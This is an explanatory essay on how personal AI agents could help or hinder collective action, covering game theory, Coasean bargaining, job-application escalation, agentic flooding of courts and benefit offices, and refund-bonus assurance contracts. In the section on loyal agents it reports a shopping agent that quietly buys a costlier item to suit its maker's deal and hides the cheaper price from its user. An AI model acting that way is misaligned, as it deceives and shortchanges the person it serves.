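# Personal AI agents as tools for collective action: assurance contracts, conditional commitments and delegated coordination

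## Why people fail to act together, and what an agent for each person might change

In a collective action problem, every member of a group would be better off if all of them did a certain thing than if none did, but conflicting individual interests discourage them from acting together. For example, a lake stays dirty although everyone who lives on it wants it clean, or tenants each pay a rent rise that they could have resisted together. Philosophers and economists have long studied these problems, mostly assuming that people must find one another and bargain for themselves.

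Personal AI agents may change that. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that takes a goal from its user and works out the steps. It can search, write to people or other agents, fill in forms and pay. Amazon, Google, OpenAI and several other companies have put agents into browsers and apps since early 2025 (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, *Designing Loyalty*, 2026). If everyone had an agent, the agents could find people to act with and bargain with them. They could also compete on their users' behalf, and keep going long after the users would have given up.

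Anthropic's one-week trial, *Project Deal*, gives some idea of how one agent per person works in practice. In December 2025 the company's AI model, Claude, interviewed employees at its San Francisco office about what they might want to sell and buy. Each employee's agent then got $100 to spend, posted listings and haggled with the others. The agents closed 186 deals, for goods ranging from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls.

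### Loyal agents

A loyal agent is an AI agent that acts for one user and pursues that user's interests as the user sees them. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks a shopping agent for an item at under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450. A loyal agent would buy at $425, but this one buys at $450 because the company behind it has a deal with the more expensive seller. The user never learns of the lower price. According to the paper, a human agent who did this would have violated the duty of loyalty in agency law.

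Agents now on the market may well fall short of this standard. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, Amazon does not tell its customers how its shopping agent weighs Amazon's own products against the alternatives. They want the law to impose a duty of loyalty on the companies that build and run agents. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* project, a collaboration with the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports, is trying to build agents designed to meet the standard.

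Even a completely loyal agent protects its user only from sellers and from the agent's own maker. Its effect on the user's neighbours depends on the kind of problem they and the user share.

### Three situations

Two households live on a small lake. Each can haul its rubbish to a landfill, which is a nuisance, or dump it in the water. In each cell, the first number is the payoff to the household choosing the row, and the second is the payoff to the other household. Higher numbers are better.

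| | Other household hauls | Other household dumps |
|---|---|---|
| **Haul** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Dump** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other household hauls, dumping brings 5 and hauling brings 3. If the other household dumps, dumping brings 1 and hauling brings 0. Each household does better by dumping whatever the other does, so both dump, and each ends up with 1 when it could have had 3. Mutual dumping is the game's only equilibrium, the only outcome in which neither household could do better by changing its own choice alone. The game is known as the prisoner's dilemma, and RAND Corporation researchers Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher tried it out on colleagues in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997).

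A loyal agent choosing once for one of these households, with no way to bind the other, would dump. The other household's agent would do the same, and both would be serving their users correctly.

A small change in the payoffs creates a quite different problem, the stag hunt. In this story, which goes back to a passage in Rousseau, two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, but either can catch a hare alone.

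| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Here a hunter who is sure the partner will hunt stag does best to do the same, since 4 beats 3. There are two equilibria, both hunting stag and both hunting hare, and both hunters prefer the first. The game is also called the assurance game, because each hunter lacks assurance that the other will cooperate. Hunting stag has the higher expected payoff only if the chance that the partner does the same is above three in four. Cooperation is harder in larger groups. If a hunt needs ten people and each of the other nine is 90% reliable, the chance that all nine turn up is about 39%. That is well below three in four, so a sensible person hunts hare even though everyone is fairly dependable and would prefer to hunt stag together.

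Many joint projects need enough people rather than all of them. Economists call the result a threshold public good. Say that 25 households live on a private road. Resurfacing it would be worth $1,000 to each of them, and the work can go ahead if at least thirteen pay $300. Nobody gets a refund if too few pay. From the point of view of any one household:

| | Fewer than 12 others pay | Exactly 12 others pay | More than 12 others pay |
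|---|---|---|---|
| **Pay** | −$300 | +$700 | +$700 |
| **Don't pay** | $0 | $0 | +$1,000 |

The household is pivotal only in the middle column, where its payment decides whether the group reaches the threshold of thirteen. In the other two columns it does better to keep its money. The bottom right-hand cell is free riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit without paying towards it. The situation has two kinds of equilibrium, one in which nobody pays and one in which exactly thirteen households do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same structure among voters, where someone who cannot tell what the others will do might reason that a vote is futile if few others turn out and superfluous if many do.

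In the road example, paying makes sense only if a household has more than a 30% chance of being pivotal. If each of the other 24 households decides by tossing a coin, the chance that exactly twelve of them pay is about 16%. That chance would be lower if the households were all equally likely to pay at any probability other than 50%. A household that can only guess will therefore keep its $300, and the road goes unrepaired, although $3,900 would have bought improvements worth $25,000 to the street.

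### What talk can fix, and what it cannot

Communication would take almost no effort if agents did the talking. Game theorists call messages that bind nobody "cheap talk". *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of AI agents exchange messages before they act. Under its rules, the messages don't have to be truthful and don't change the payoffs.

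In the stag hunt, saying "I'll be there" can be enough. It is believable because, with the payoffs above, a hunter who plans to catch hares gets 3 either way and gains nothing by misleading anyone. If a second hare hunter reduced the catch, a hare hunter would benefit from sending the partner after a stag, and the promise would be less believable. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), four AI agents played a stag hunt with a round of messages before each choice, and the messages helped them cooperate.

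In the prisoner's dilemma, the same promise does not work on its own, because a household that convinces its neighbour it will haul gains most by then dumping. The payoffs themselves have to change. Suppose both households hand a deposit to a third party, who keeps it if the depositor dumps. If the deposit is more than 2 in the units of the table, dumping brings less than 3 against a neighbour who hauls and less than 0 against one who dumps, so hauling is the better choice either way. But neither household should bind itself alone, because it would then haul and get 0 while its neighbour dumped and got 5. Each needs a conditional commitment, which is a binding promise to act in a stated way if others act in a stated way.

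The private road falls somewhere in between. Households can talk and agree on a list of thirteen payers, and a household that is certain it is one of exactly thirteen has good reason to pay because its payment is pivotal. But each would rather be among the twelve who are spared, so they have plenty to argue about before they agree on a list. An assurance contract, a pledge that is void or refunded if too few others pledge, removes the −$300 outcome but leaves the temptation of the +$1,000.

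People often do better than these tables predict, partly because they care what others think of them. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented communities that look after shared resources without state regulation or private ownership. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, experiments suggest that the desire for other people's good opinion weakens as groups get larger, and it competes with the wish not to be the sucker who contributes while everyone else benefits. It is unclear whether agents would inherit either motive. A loyal agent pursues its user's interests as the user sees them, which for many users includes being a decent neighbour. An agent told only to get the best deal might leave that out.

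### The cost of striking a deal

David Hume described both obstacles in 1739–40. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own together, he wrote, because each can easily learn what the other thinks and each sees that the project will be abandoned if he fails to do his part. A thousand people could not, because they would struggle to work out so complicated a plan and struggle more to carry it out, while each looked for an excuse and "would lay the whole burden on others". Better communication might ease the planning problem, but the excuses come from the incentive to free ride, which remains however much people talk.

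Economists classify much of this as transaction costs, meaning the costs of finding partners, agreeing on terms and enforcing them. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) made the idea famous with an example about cattle. A rancher's steers stray onto a farmer's land and eat the crop, which sells at $1 a ton. Two steers destroy three tons a year and three steers destroy six, so the third steer costs the farmer $3 a year. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, the rancher keeps the third steer only if it earns more than that $3 plus its other costs. If the law lets the cattle roam, the farmer will offer up to $3 to have the third steer removed, and a rancher who keeps it gives up that money. The steer costs the rancher $3 either way, so the law affects who pays whom but not the size of the herd.

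All of this assumes that bargaining is free, which Coase called "a very unrealistic assumption". Bargainers have to find out whom to deal with, state their terms, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. When those steps cost more than the deal would gain, no deal happens and the initial legal rights largely settle the outcome. Coase thought direct government regulation might work better than private bargains for smoke that drifts over a vast number of people. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, ranks the theorem that economists drew from this article among the most influential and controversial ideas in post-war economics.

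In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier argues that AI agents could come close to making Coase's unrealistic assumption of costless bargaining true. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Krier describes each agent as a "fiduciary extension of yourself" that would pass on its user's preferences and circumstances to millions of other agents, such as that the user will put up with loud music on a Saturday but not a Sunday, or has a child with asthma. A delivery truck's agent would then see a higher price for entering the child's street, and would pay it or take another route. In the boldest example, a factory wants to increase its emissions, and the agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition "in a nanosecond" and name a single price for their consent. At present such residents lose out because organising them costs too much, while the factory's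 owner needs no organising. Krier argues that the agents would solve this collective action problem at once.

That goes too far, because the outcome depends on who holds the legal right at the start. In Krier's version, the factory must buy the residents' consent, so every resident has a reason to join the coalition (or to hold out for an absurd sum, a danger for which Krier proposes remedies). If the factory already has its permit, the residents must raise the money to buy it off. The cleaner air reaches everyone, whether or not they paid, so each household hopes that enough others will pay, as with the private road. Faster agents would quickly find and ask all 10,000 residents, but they would also work out that their own users could benefit without paying.

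Krier concedes much of this objection, accepting that starting rights affect who ends up richer and which deal people reach. Krier leaves the choice of those rights to existing law and democratic politics, and insists that courts are needed to make a company pay if its truck's agent agrees to a fee and the company then refuses. For small sums, Krier suggests automated escrow and reputation systems. The case therefore depends heavily on enforcement, the item on Coase's list that easier communication does least to reduce. If agents made enforcement easy as well, even the two households on the lake could reach their bargain.

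The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues make a more cautious version of the argument in *The Coasean Singularity?*. They observe that agents can learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost. An agent can also run many negotiations at once and start them months early, because it is limited by computing power rather than a person's patience. This could make it practical to organise markets in ways that work in theory but have seen little use because they demand too much of people. For instance, one well-known method of matching workers to employers requires each side to rank all its options. Hardly anyone would do this, but an agent could derive the ranking from a few paragraphs written by its user. Shahidi and colleagues also expect agents to lower the cost of enforcing commitments, but they have no field evidence for this.

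Shahidi and colleagues also say that adopting an agent can be rational for each person and still leave everyone with a poor result. In their example, once an agent can write a tailored cover letter for next to nothing, job applicants send far more of them, employers face higher screening costs, and the right candidate becomes harder to pick out. An applicant who holds back while the others do not falls behind, as in a prisoner's dilemma. They treat whether agents leave people better off overall as an empirical question. Rothschild, in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, a comment on their chapter, doubts that the fall in costs will happen by itself, because large platforms can restrict how outside agents communicate within their systems and have a commercial motive to do so.

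The flood of applications is a small example of escalation, in which each user's agent puts in more effort because the others do, and the users as a group end up worse off. Loyal agents will escalate whenever holding back would hurt their own user, and experiments already show some of this. Yet an agent that can send 500 applications overnight could also contact 500 rival applicants' agents and propose a limit, provided that the limit would bind them all. Easier communication helps both escalation and cooperation, so the question is when the cooperation that agents make possible outweighs the escalation they cause.

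## How agents that each serve one user escalate competition

Suppose ten people compete for a prize worth 100 to each of them, such as a job or a research grant, and each person's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who used it to study the money people spend seeking political favours. If each person delegates to a loyal agent, all ten agents can do their jobs properly and leave their users no better off.

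### The arithmetic of a contest

Start without agents, and let each unit of effort cost 1. A user who spends *x* while the other nine spend *Y* between them can expect

100*x* / (*x* + *Y*) − *x*

One more unit of spending adds 100*Y* / (*x* + *Y*)² to a user's expected winnings, so it is worthwhile as long as that amount is more than 1. In equilibrium all ten users spend the same amount, so the other nine spend *Y* = 9*x* in total, and the last unit adds 900*x* / (10*x*)², or 9/*x*. That equals 1 when *x* is 9. Each user therefore spends 9 for a one-in-ten chance at 100 and comes out 1 ahead on average. With *n* users and a prize of *V*, each spends (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*² and comes out *V*/*n*² ahead on average.

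If nobody spent anything and the winner were drawn at random, each user could expect to gain 10 on average. If everyone spent 1, each would still net 9 on average. But when the others hold back, a large bid becomes more attractive. If nine users spent only 1 each, the tenth would do best to spend 21, which would win seven times in ten and net 49 on average.

If every user now has an agent that cuts the cost of a unit of effort from 1 to 0.1, each user keeps adding effort until 9 divided by their effort equals 0.1, which happens at 90 units. Each user still spends 9 and still has a one in ten chance of winning and an expected payoff of 1. But whoever runs the contest now has to review 900 units of effort in total instead of 90.

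It may seem odd that anyone would get an agent on these terms. The reason is that the first person to get one does extremely well:

| | Effort | Spending | Chance of winning | Expected payoff | Total effort to process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody competes | 0 | 0 | 10% | 10 | 0 |
| Ten users, no agents | 9 each | 9 each | 10% | 1 | 90 |
| One user has an agent: that user | 89 | 8.9 | 90% | 81 | 99 |
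| One user has an agent: each of the others | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 0.01 | 99 |
| All ten have agents | 90 each | 9 each | 10% | 1 | 900 |

The nine who are left behind have every reason to catch up, and once they have done so the advantage disappears.

The result assumes that the prize is fixed, that effort benefits no one except by helping them win, and that the number of contestants stays at ten. If agents made competing easier and another ten people joined, each user would spend 4.75 and keep 0.25, and the group's total spending would rise from 90 to 95. Real competitions depart from these assumptions to different degrees.

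### Job applications

Hiring comes fairly close, because a vacancy goes to one applicant however many apply. The largest dataset comes from Ashby, which sells recruiting software. *Recruiter Productivity* (Perry, 2026) analysed more than 109 million applications for 247,000 jobs between January 2021 and March 2026. Recruiters now process roughly 291 applications per hire, up from about 100 in early 2021, according to Ashby figures published by Axios (2026). The level varies with whose customers one counts. *The Hire Standard* (2026), from Greenhouse, another recruiting-software firm, gives 194 for the United States.

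AI is not the only cause. *Job-Seekers Find the Market 'Challenging to Break Through'* (Shibu, 2026) reported that US job openings were at their second-lowest level in five years at the start of 2026. Fewer openings would raise the number of applications per job even if everyone still wrote them by hand, and the industry's figures don't separate the two effects.

Employers have responded by automating too. About 63% of US applicants have had an interview with an AI system, according to Axios, and only 21% of recruiters were very confident that their systems weren't weeding out qualified people. The extra applications don't seem to have stopped firms from hiring. HR Dive, summarising Ashby's research, reports that recruiters are back to about seven hires a quarter each after a dip in 2022–23, and that the time it takes to fill a job has levelled out. The contest model predicts roughly this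 result, with about the same number of hires per recruiter but three times as many applications per hire.

A better test comes from Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short remote jobs. In April 2023 the site gave subscribers to its more expensive plans a button that wrote a cover letter tailored to the job. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, compared workers who had the button with workers who didn't, using 5.8 million bids. Access made letters more tailored and raised the chance of a callback by about 5%, although the callback estimate is fragile. Across the market, the link between a tailored letter and a callback weakened by 52%. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring or wages.

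So the button gave individual workers a small edge at best, and Cui and colleagues detected no benefit to workers as a group. It also destroyed a useful signal of effort. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found that before language models arrived, a customised proposal on the site signalled that the worker had spent time reading the job post and answering it. Once anyone could produce one with a click, employers relied more on workers' past ratings, which helps established workers and hurts newcomers. The contest model leaves out this loss because it treats effort as worthless.

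Freelancer.com also limits how many bids a worker can send each month, from 6 on the free plan to 100 on the cheapest plan that included the button. Workers could therefore compete much more easily by improving their letters than by sending more of them. Most job boards have no such cap, and applicants now use far stronger AI than they had in 2023, so the effects elsewhere may well be larger.

### Agentic flooding

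Much the same effort goes into the claims, complaints and comments that government offices receive. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) defines agentic flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that substantially strains a service. The paper collects 84 potential cases in 11 jurisdictions.

They looked for cases in 12 countries and 13 areas of government, such as benefits, tax and the courts. A language model with web search proposed 2,288 services that might be affected. Further model calls gathered evidence on nearly all of these, and a human reviewer made the final decision on each. A service qualified only if AI could plausibly make requests easier to submit, there was evidence that demand had changed, and an official or a reputable outside source had publicly blamed AI for the change. Fewer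 than one in twenty services qualified.

Officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases, and only third parties did in the other 26. Schmitz and colleagues argue that any other explanation would require many separate bodies to make the same mistake independently. This is reasonable, but officials in different countries read similar news about AI, so their mistakes may not be independent. Only 25 cases include figures on volume over time, and some of the surges began before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Schmitz and colleagues accept that their method can't show how much of any surge AI caused, or how common flooding is.

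The term "agentic" is also premature. In 87% of the cases, people used a language model to write the text, and they almost always handled the rest of the process themselves. Schmitz and colleagues found no clear sign yet of agents that navigate government websites alone. Paperwork became longer and more complicated in 90% of the cases, and the number of requests rose in 60%. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims, and some of the letters they received were more than 4,000 pages long.

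The strain so far is moderate, and governments have ways to respond. In 21 cases they introduced AI tools, such as software that sorts public comments. In 14 they made submitting harder. Japanese authorities, for example, blocked some submissions to a public consultation based on internet address. Such measures are quick to introduce, but fees and compulsory appointments most deter poorer and less confident people, including those with valid claims.

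### Telling access from waste

People who haven't claimed what they are owed are the main reason not to treat every surge in claims as a contest. If two tenants are each owed a refund, one tenant's claim takes nothing from the other except a place in the queue. Difficult forms and legal language have kept many people from claiming what the law already gives them, and some governments rely on this. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions sets its benefit budgets according to how many people have claimed in the past. An agent that finds an entitlement and fills in the form helps its user, and the extra claim means the system is working as written. Schmitz and colleagues make this argument, but they don't measure how many valid new claims AI has produced.

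US federal courts provide the best data. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that people without lawyers brought or defended about 11% of non-prisoner civil cases for two decades, then 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The number of such cases rose from an average of about 23,000 a year to 41,490. Almost all of the increase came from plaintiffs without lawyers, and cases in which both sides had lawyers did not decline.

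How much of this is due to AI is in dispute. A critic in Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that filings began rising in 2021, when household debt was growing, and that the biggest jump came in 2025, as federal agencies were dropping enforcement cases that might have protected people. The first objection is weaker because the share of cases without lawyers stayed flat until 2024, but the second is harder to answer. In *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), who work for an AI company, found an increase of 6.6 percentage points in ordinary cases relative to prisoners' petitions in the same districts, or 5.7 after allowing for earlier trends. Their comparison removes anything that affected both groups alike, but prisoners don't share the debts and consumer disputes of people outside, so economic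 hardship could still explain part of the gap.

The courts also show signs of escalation. The number of docket entries (motions, replies, orders and so on) in the first 180 days of a case rose from 16.9 before AI to 23.3 in mid-2025 for cases without a lawyer, and from 18.2 to 22.5 for cases with lawyers. Shah and Levy warn of an arms race in which both sides file more without settling more disputes. Congress fixes the number of federal judges, and current guidance bars them from using AI to draft opinions, so judges have little room to work through the extra filings faster.

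Average approval rates are a poor guide to whether the additional cases were worth bringing. If a benefits office approves 400 of 1,000 claims before agents arrive and 700 of 2,000 afterwards, its approval rate falls from 40% to 35%, but 300 more people receive what they are owed. If instead the same 1,000 people sent letters twice as long and the office still approved 400, the extra reading would be wasted. Whether additional filings are worthwhile depends on how many valid claims they produce relative to the burden of processing them, including the longer wait for everyone else.

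Shah and Levy's figures allow a rough version of this calculation. Among cases without lawyers that finished within 180 days, the quarterly total rose from about 2,000 to over 4,000, and settlements rose from about 390 to over 900. About a quarter of the additional cases therefore settled, compared with a fifth of the earlier ones. By this measure, the new cases look no worse than the old. However, a settlement doesn't prove that a claim was good, since a defendant may pay to avoid the cost of fighting. Outright wins remained below 1%.

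*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined the complaints themselves and found a less encouraging result. Cohen-Sasson flagged complaints whose style suggested AI and compared them with others that people without lawyers had drafted in the same period. The flagged complaints cited more law, but judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others, and they won no more often. Cohen-Sasson calls this access to drafting rather than access to a remedy. People who hadn't appeared in the data before filed 79% of the flagged complaints and 70% of the others, which is evidence against a few habitual litigants being behind the surge. It might also explain some of the dismissals, if newcomers do worse with or without AI.

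The evidence from the courts is mixed, but leans towards some real gain in access, along with a growing workload for judges. An office that wanted a firmer answer could decide a random sample of the additional claims with unusual care and count how many were valid and came from people who had never claimed before. It could also check whether longer submissions change any decisions. If they don't, a page limit would reduce the reading without hurting claimants. Extra applications for a job opening can't increase the number of people hired, so they help only if they lead the employer to a better match. On Freelancer.com, Cui and colleagues found no change in how many jobs workers completed.

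### Crowding by similar agents

Agents can also make their users worse off without trying to outdo anyone. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 copies of one GPT model repeatedly chose between two identical roads. A road takes 20 minutes when empty and 100 when everyone is on it, so an even split gives everybody a 60-minute trip. Each day the agents got a tip naming the road that had been less crowded the day before. With the tip alone, the average trip took 64 minutes.

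The researchers added a sentence warning that many drivers would see the same tip and switch, so the recommended road might become congested. The average trip rose to 95 minutes because about 96% of the agents stayed on the crowded road, expecting the others to switch. With 47 agents on the crowded road and 3 on the other, any of the 47 could have cut a 95-minute trip to 26 minutes by switching alone. The agents still hadn't found this improvement after 100 rounds.

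The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. The same warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 5 minutes for Gemini 3.5 Flash. When Ezaki and colleagues let the original model reason before it chose, its average time under the warning fell to between 70 and 75 minutes. But more reasoning doesn't reliably prevent crowding, since agents using a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, crowded onto one road at its default reasoning setting even without the warning. All the prompts asked agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged this second-guessing.

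Groups of 20 people who got the same warning averaged about 62 minutes, because some habitually followed it and others habitually went against it, which roughly cancelled out. When five people shared the roads with fifteen agents, the people learned to take the empty road and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80. Anyone who had delegated the choice to one of those agents would have done much worse than someone who chose for themselves.

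*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) found that using a mix of different models can reduce or increase overload, depending on how scarce the resource is. In the experiment, seven very small language models competed for limited capacity. When fewer than about half of them could use it at once, diverse models that learned from experience overloaded it more often than identical agents that each decided by an independent coin toss. With more capacity, the diverse models did better.

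Crowding and escalation can look alike because both leave a group of users worse off than they needed to be, but only escalation is an equilibrium. On the crowded road, one user could save 69 minutes by switching alone. That user's agent is serving them badly, and a better agent would fix the problem for them without anybody else's consent. In the contest, an agent that spends 9 is already doing the best it can, and a cleverer one would spend the same. The users can do better only through a rule or an agreement that limits all of them.

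Hiring probably involves both crowding and escalation. In *For every 10 jobs, there are 2,539 applicants* (Royle, 2026), Greenhouse's chief executive, Daniel Chait, complains that most applicants chase the same famous companies. An agent that steered its user towards a good but less obvious employer would help that user immediately, whatever other agents did, and would ease the crowding but not the escalation.

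## How assurance contracts and refund bonuses work

Job applicants who want to limit their applications and neighbours who want to mend a road both need a way to commit without the risk of being the only ones who do. The simplest way is an assurance contract, which the crowdfunding site Kickstarter uses. Backers pledge money to a project and pay only if pledges reach its target by a deadline.

### Ten households and a drain

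Suppose a street of ten households floods every winter. A drain would cost $800 and be worth $100 to each household. An organiser offers to build it if all ten households pledge $80 each by Friday. Households that accept put their $80 somewhere the organiser can't yet spend it. If all ten have pledged by Friday, the organiser takes the $800 and builds the drain. If nine or fewer have pledged, everyone who did gets their money back.

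| | All nine others pledge | At least one other doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Pledge** | +$20 | $0 |
| **Don't pledge** | $0 | $0 |

A household on the private road could lose $300 by paying when too few others did, but here no household can end up worse off. This matters even among people who don't want to free ride. The economist Alex Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, imagines a town where everyone would refuse to free ride but nobody knows this about the others. When the river rises, each of them may still stay at home for fear that too few others will help, because half a flood wall is useless. A refund deals with that fear. In the drain example, free riding is also impossible, since the work can't start without every household's money.

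The contract can still fail. If two households aren't going to pledge, no other household can change the result by pledging, so none has a reason to. Of the 1,024 possible combinations of who pledges and who doesn't, 1,014 are equilibria, and the drain gets built in only one of them.

One argument for pledging is that a pledge costs nothing and might help, so everyone may as well make one. Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, made this argument rigorous. They studied people who know how much each of them values the project and choose how much to give. They showed that outcomes in which the project fails are ruled out once everyone allows for a small chance that others will act by mistake. However, Cason and Zubrickas (2019), in *Donation-Based Crowdfunding with Refund Bonuses*, point out that the argument works for a single project but not when several compete for the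 same people's money.

Pledging also takes time. If reading the terms and paying takes a dollar's worth of it, pledging is worthwhile only if the chance that all nine others will pledge is above 5%. When each of the nine is 70% likely to pledge, that chance is 4%. So all ten households could reasonably ignore the letter even if they all like the idea.

If early doubts put off later backers, we would expect failed projects to miss their targets by a wide margin, and Kickstarter's record looks a lot like this. By October 2018 about 36% of its projects had reached their targets, and 84% of those that failed had raised a fifth of the target or less. But many of the failed projects were no doubt bad ideas, and a typical backer is buying a product rather than a public good.

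### Paying people when a campaign fails

Tabarrok's remedy is a refund bonus. The organiser promises that if the campaign misses its threshold, everyone who pledged gets their money back plus, say, $5.

| | All nine others pledge | At least one other doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Pledge** | +$20 | +$5 |
| **Don't pledge** | $0 | $0 |

Pledging is now a dominant strategy, meaning that it beats abstaining whatever the other households do, so even a household that expects its neighbours to let it down has a clear reason to pledge. All ten therefore pledge, the drain gets built and the organiser pays no bonuses. Deposit insurance works in a similar way, since savers who know they will get their money back have no reason to start a run on the bank. In theory the bonus can be tiny, as long as it covers the trouble of pledging. The organiser can lose at most $45 on bonuses, if nine households pledge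 and one doesn't.

In Tabarrok's model, the organiser is a profit-seeking entrepreneur. If the drain is worth $100 to each household, the entrepreneur can charge $99.99 and keep almost $200. Tabarrok expects competition between entrepreneurs to push the price down towards $80. Either way, somebody will offer the contract whenever the drain is worth more to the street than it costs.

The proof that pledging is dominant needs quite strong assumptions: everyone values the good equally, the entrepreneur knows that value, and the threshold is the whole group. If one household values the drain at $60 and expects the others to pledge, it will turn down a contract that charges it $80. The other nine then collect $5 each and the street floods. The contract also fails if a household is away on holiday and misses the offer. If each household has a 95% chance of seeing the offer in time, there is only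 about a 60% chance that all ten will.

Tabarrok identifies one case in which pledging is the dominant strategy at any threshold. If the organiser can exclude non-payers, as with a toll bridge, people who abstain always get nothing, while those who pledge get either the bridge at a fair price or the bonus. However, free riding is not the main difficulty when non-payers can be excluded.

### When two households can stay out

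An organiser who worries about absentees will want a lower threshold. Suppose the drain costs only $400, and the work goes ahead if at least eight of the ten households pledge $50. The bonus is still $5.

| | Fewer than 7 others pledge | Exactly 7 others pledge | 8 or 9 others pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pledge** | +$5 | +$50 | +$50 |
| **Don't pledge** | $0 | $0 | +$100 |

In the bottom right-hand cell, pledging is no longer dominant, because a household that knows eight others have pledged saves $50 by free riding. With six pledges or fewer, any household that hasn't pledged would still gain the $5 bonus by joining. With seven, its pledge would get the drain built and leave it $50 better off. The only stable outcomes in which each household makes a definite choice therefore have exactly eight pledges. Tabarrok proves the equivalent for any group and threshold, provided the good is worth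 more to each person than the price. In each of these outcomes the drain gets built, eight households come out $50 ahead and two come out $100 ahead.

There are 45 ways to choose the two households that don't pledge, and the contract doesn't specify which two. If the households can't talk and all reason alike, the natural prediction is that each pledges with the same probability. Without a bonus, they are indifferent between pledging and not pledging when that probability is 75%, which gets the drain built 53% of the time. (Without a bonus, nobody pledging is also an equilibrium.) A $5 bonus raises the probability of pledging to about 77% and the chance of success to 57%. A $25 bonus raises the chance of success to about 68%, but the organiser may owe as much as $175 if the campaign fails.

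*Breaking Ground* (2026), a post on Tabarrok's economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes a laboratory experiment in which several owners must agree to sell before a deal goes through, and those who hold out can earn more. By the second half of the sessions, groups with a refund bonus reached the threshold nearly twice as often as groups without one.

### Bonuses in proportion to the pledge

Both versions of the drain contract ask everyone for the same amount. In practice people value things differently, and crowdfunding sites let them choose what to give. Zubrickas (2014), in *The provision point mechanism with refund bonuses*, adapted the bonus to this case by setting aside a fixed fund and dividing it among contributors in proportion to their pledges. Take someone who values the good at *v* and pledges *x*, when all pledges add up to *X*, the target is *C* and the bonus fund is *B*.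 That person's payoff is

*v* − *x*, if *X* is at least *C*

(*x* / *X*) × *B*, if *X* is less than *C*

While the total stays short of the target, anyone can get a larger share of the bonus fund by pledging more, and they risk nothing because their pledge is refunded. Competition for the bonus therefore pushes the total up to the target, at which point no bonus is paid.

Once pledges exactly meet the target, a contributor can make the campaign fail by trimming a pledge by a cent, and collect a bonus of roughly (*x* / *C*) × *B*. The outcome is stable only if every contributor prefers the good to the bonus, so *v* − *x* has to be at least *xB* / *C*. This means nobody will pledge more than *vC* / (*C* + *B*). Adding these limits across the group shows that the fund *B* can't exceed the total value of the good minus its cost.

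The households value the $800 drain at $1,000 in total, so the ceiling on the bonus fund is $200. With a fund of exactly $200, no household will pledge more than $80, so the only equilibrium is for all ten to pledge $80. If one household values the drain at $150 and another at $50, they pledge $120 and $40, which is still 80% of what the drain is worth to each. With a smaller fund of $40, a household that values the drain at $100 might pledge as much as $95 while others pay less, so the bonus also limits how unfair the split can be. With a fund of $300 there is no stable outcome, because whenever the pledges reach the target, some household would rather have the bonus than the drain. Cason and Zubrickas (2017), in *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*, tested bonuses of 25% to 75% in the laboratory and found that very large ones did reduce the success rate.

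Setting the bonus fund correctly requires a fair idea of the good's total value to everyone. If people can watch the total pledged rise, Chandra, Gujar and Narahari predict in *Crowdfunding Public Projects with Provision Point* that everyone will wait for the deadline, because a pledge made at the last second earns the same bonus as one made on the first day. Damle, Moti and colleagues (2018) call this a race condition in *Designing Refund Bonus Schemes for Provision Point Mechanism in Civic Crowdfunding* and propose simple formulas that shrink the bonus as the campaign goes on.

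### What happened in the laboratory

The fullest test is *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021). The researchers put 280 Purdue University undergraduates into groups of ten and gave each group two projects at a time, open for two minutes. Each project needed 300 experimental dollars (US$6). Each student was privately told how much a project was worth to them, a random amount between 20 and 100 experimental dollars. A project's total value to the group averaged 600, and every project was worth funding. The students could see each pledge as it came in and could add to their own pledges but not withdraw them.

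| | No bonus | 20% bonus on any pledge | 20% bonus on pledges in the first minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns that reached the target | 43.5% | 60.5% | 67.0% |
| Average shortfall when they didn't | 86 | 29 | 50 |
| Campaigns in which someone became pivotal | 65% | 94% | 89% |
| Median time at which that happened | 88 seconds | 110 seconds | 58 seconds |
| Average bonus paid per campaign | none | 21 | 13 |

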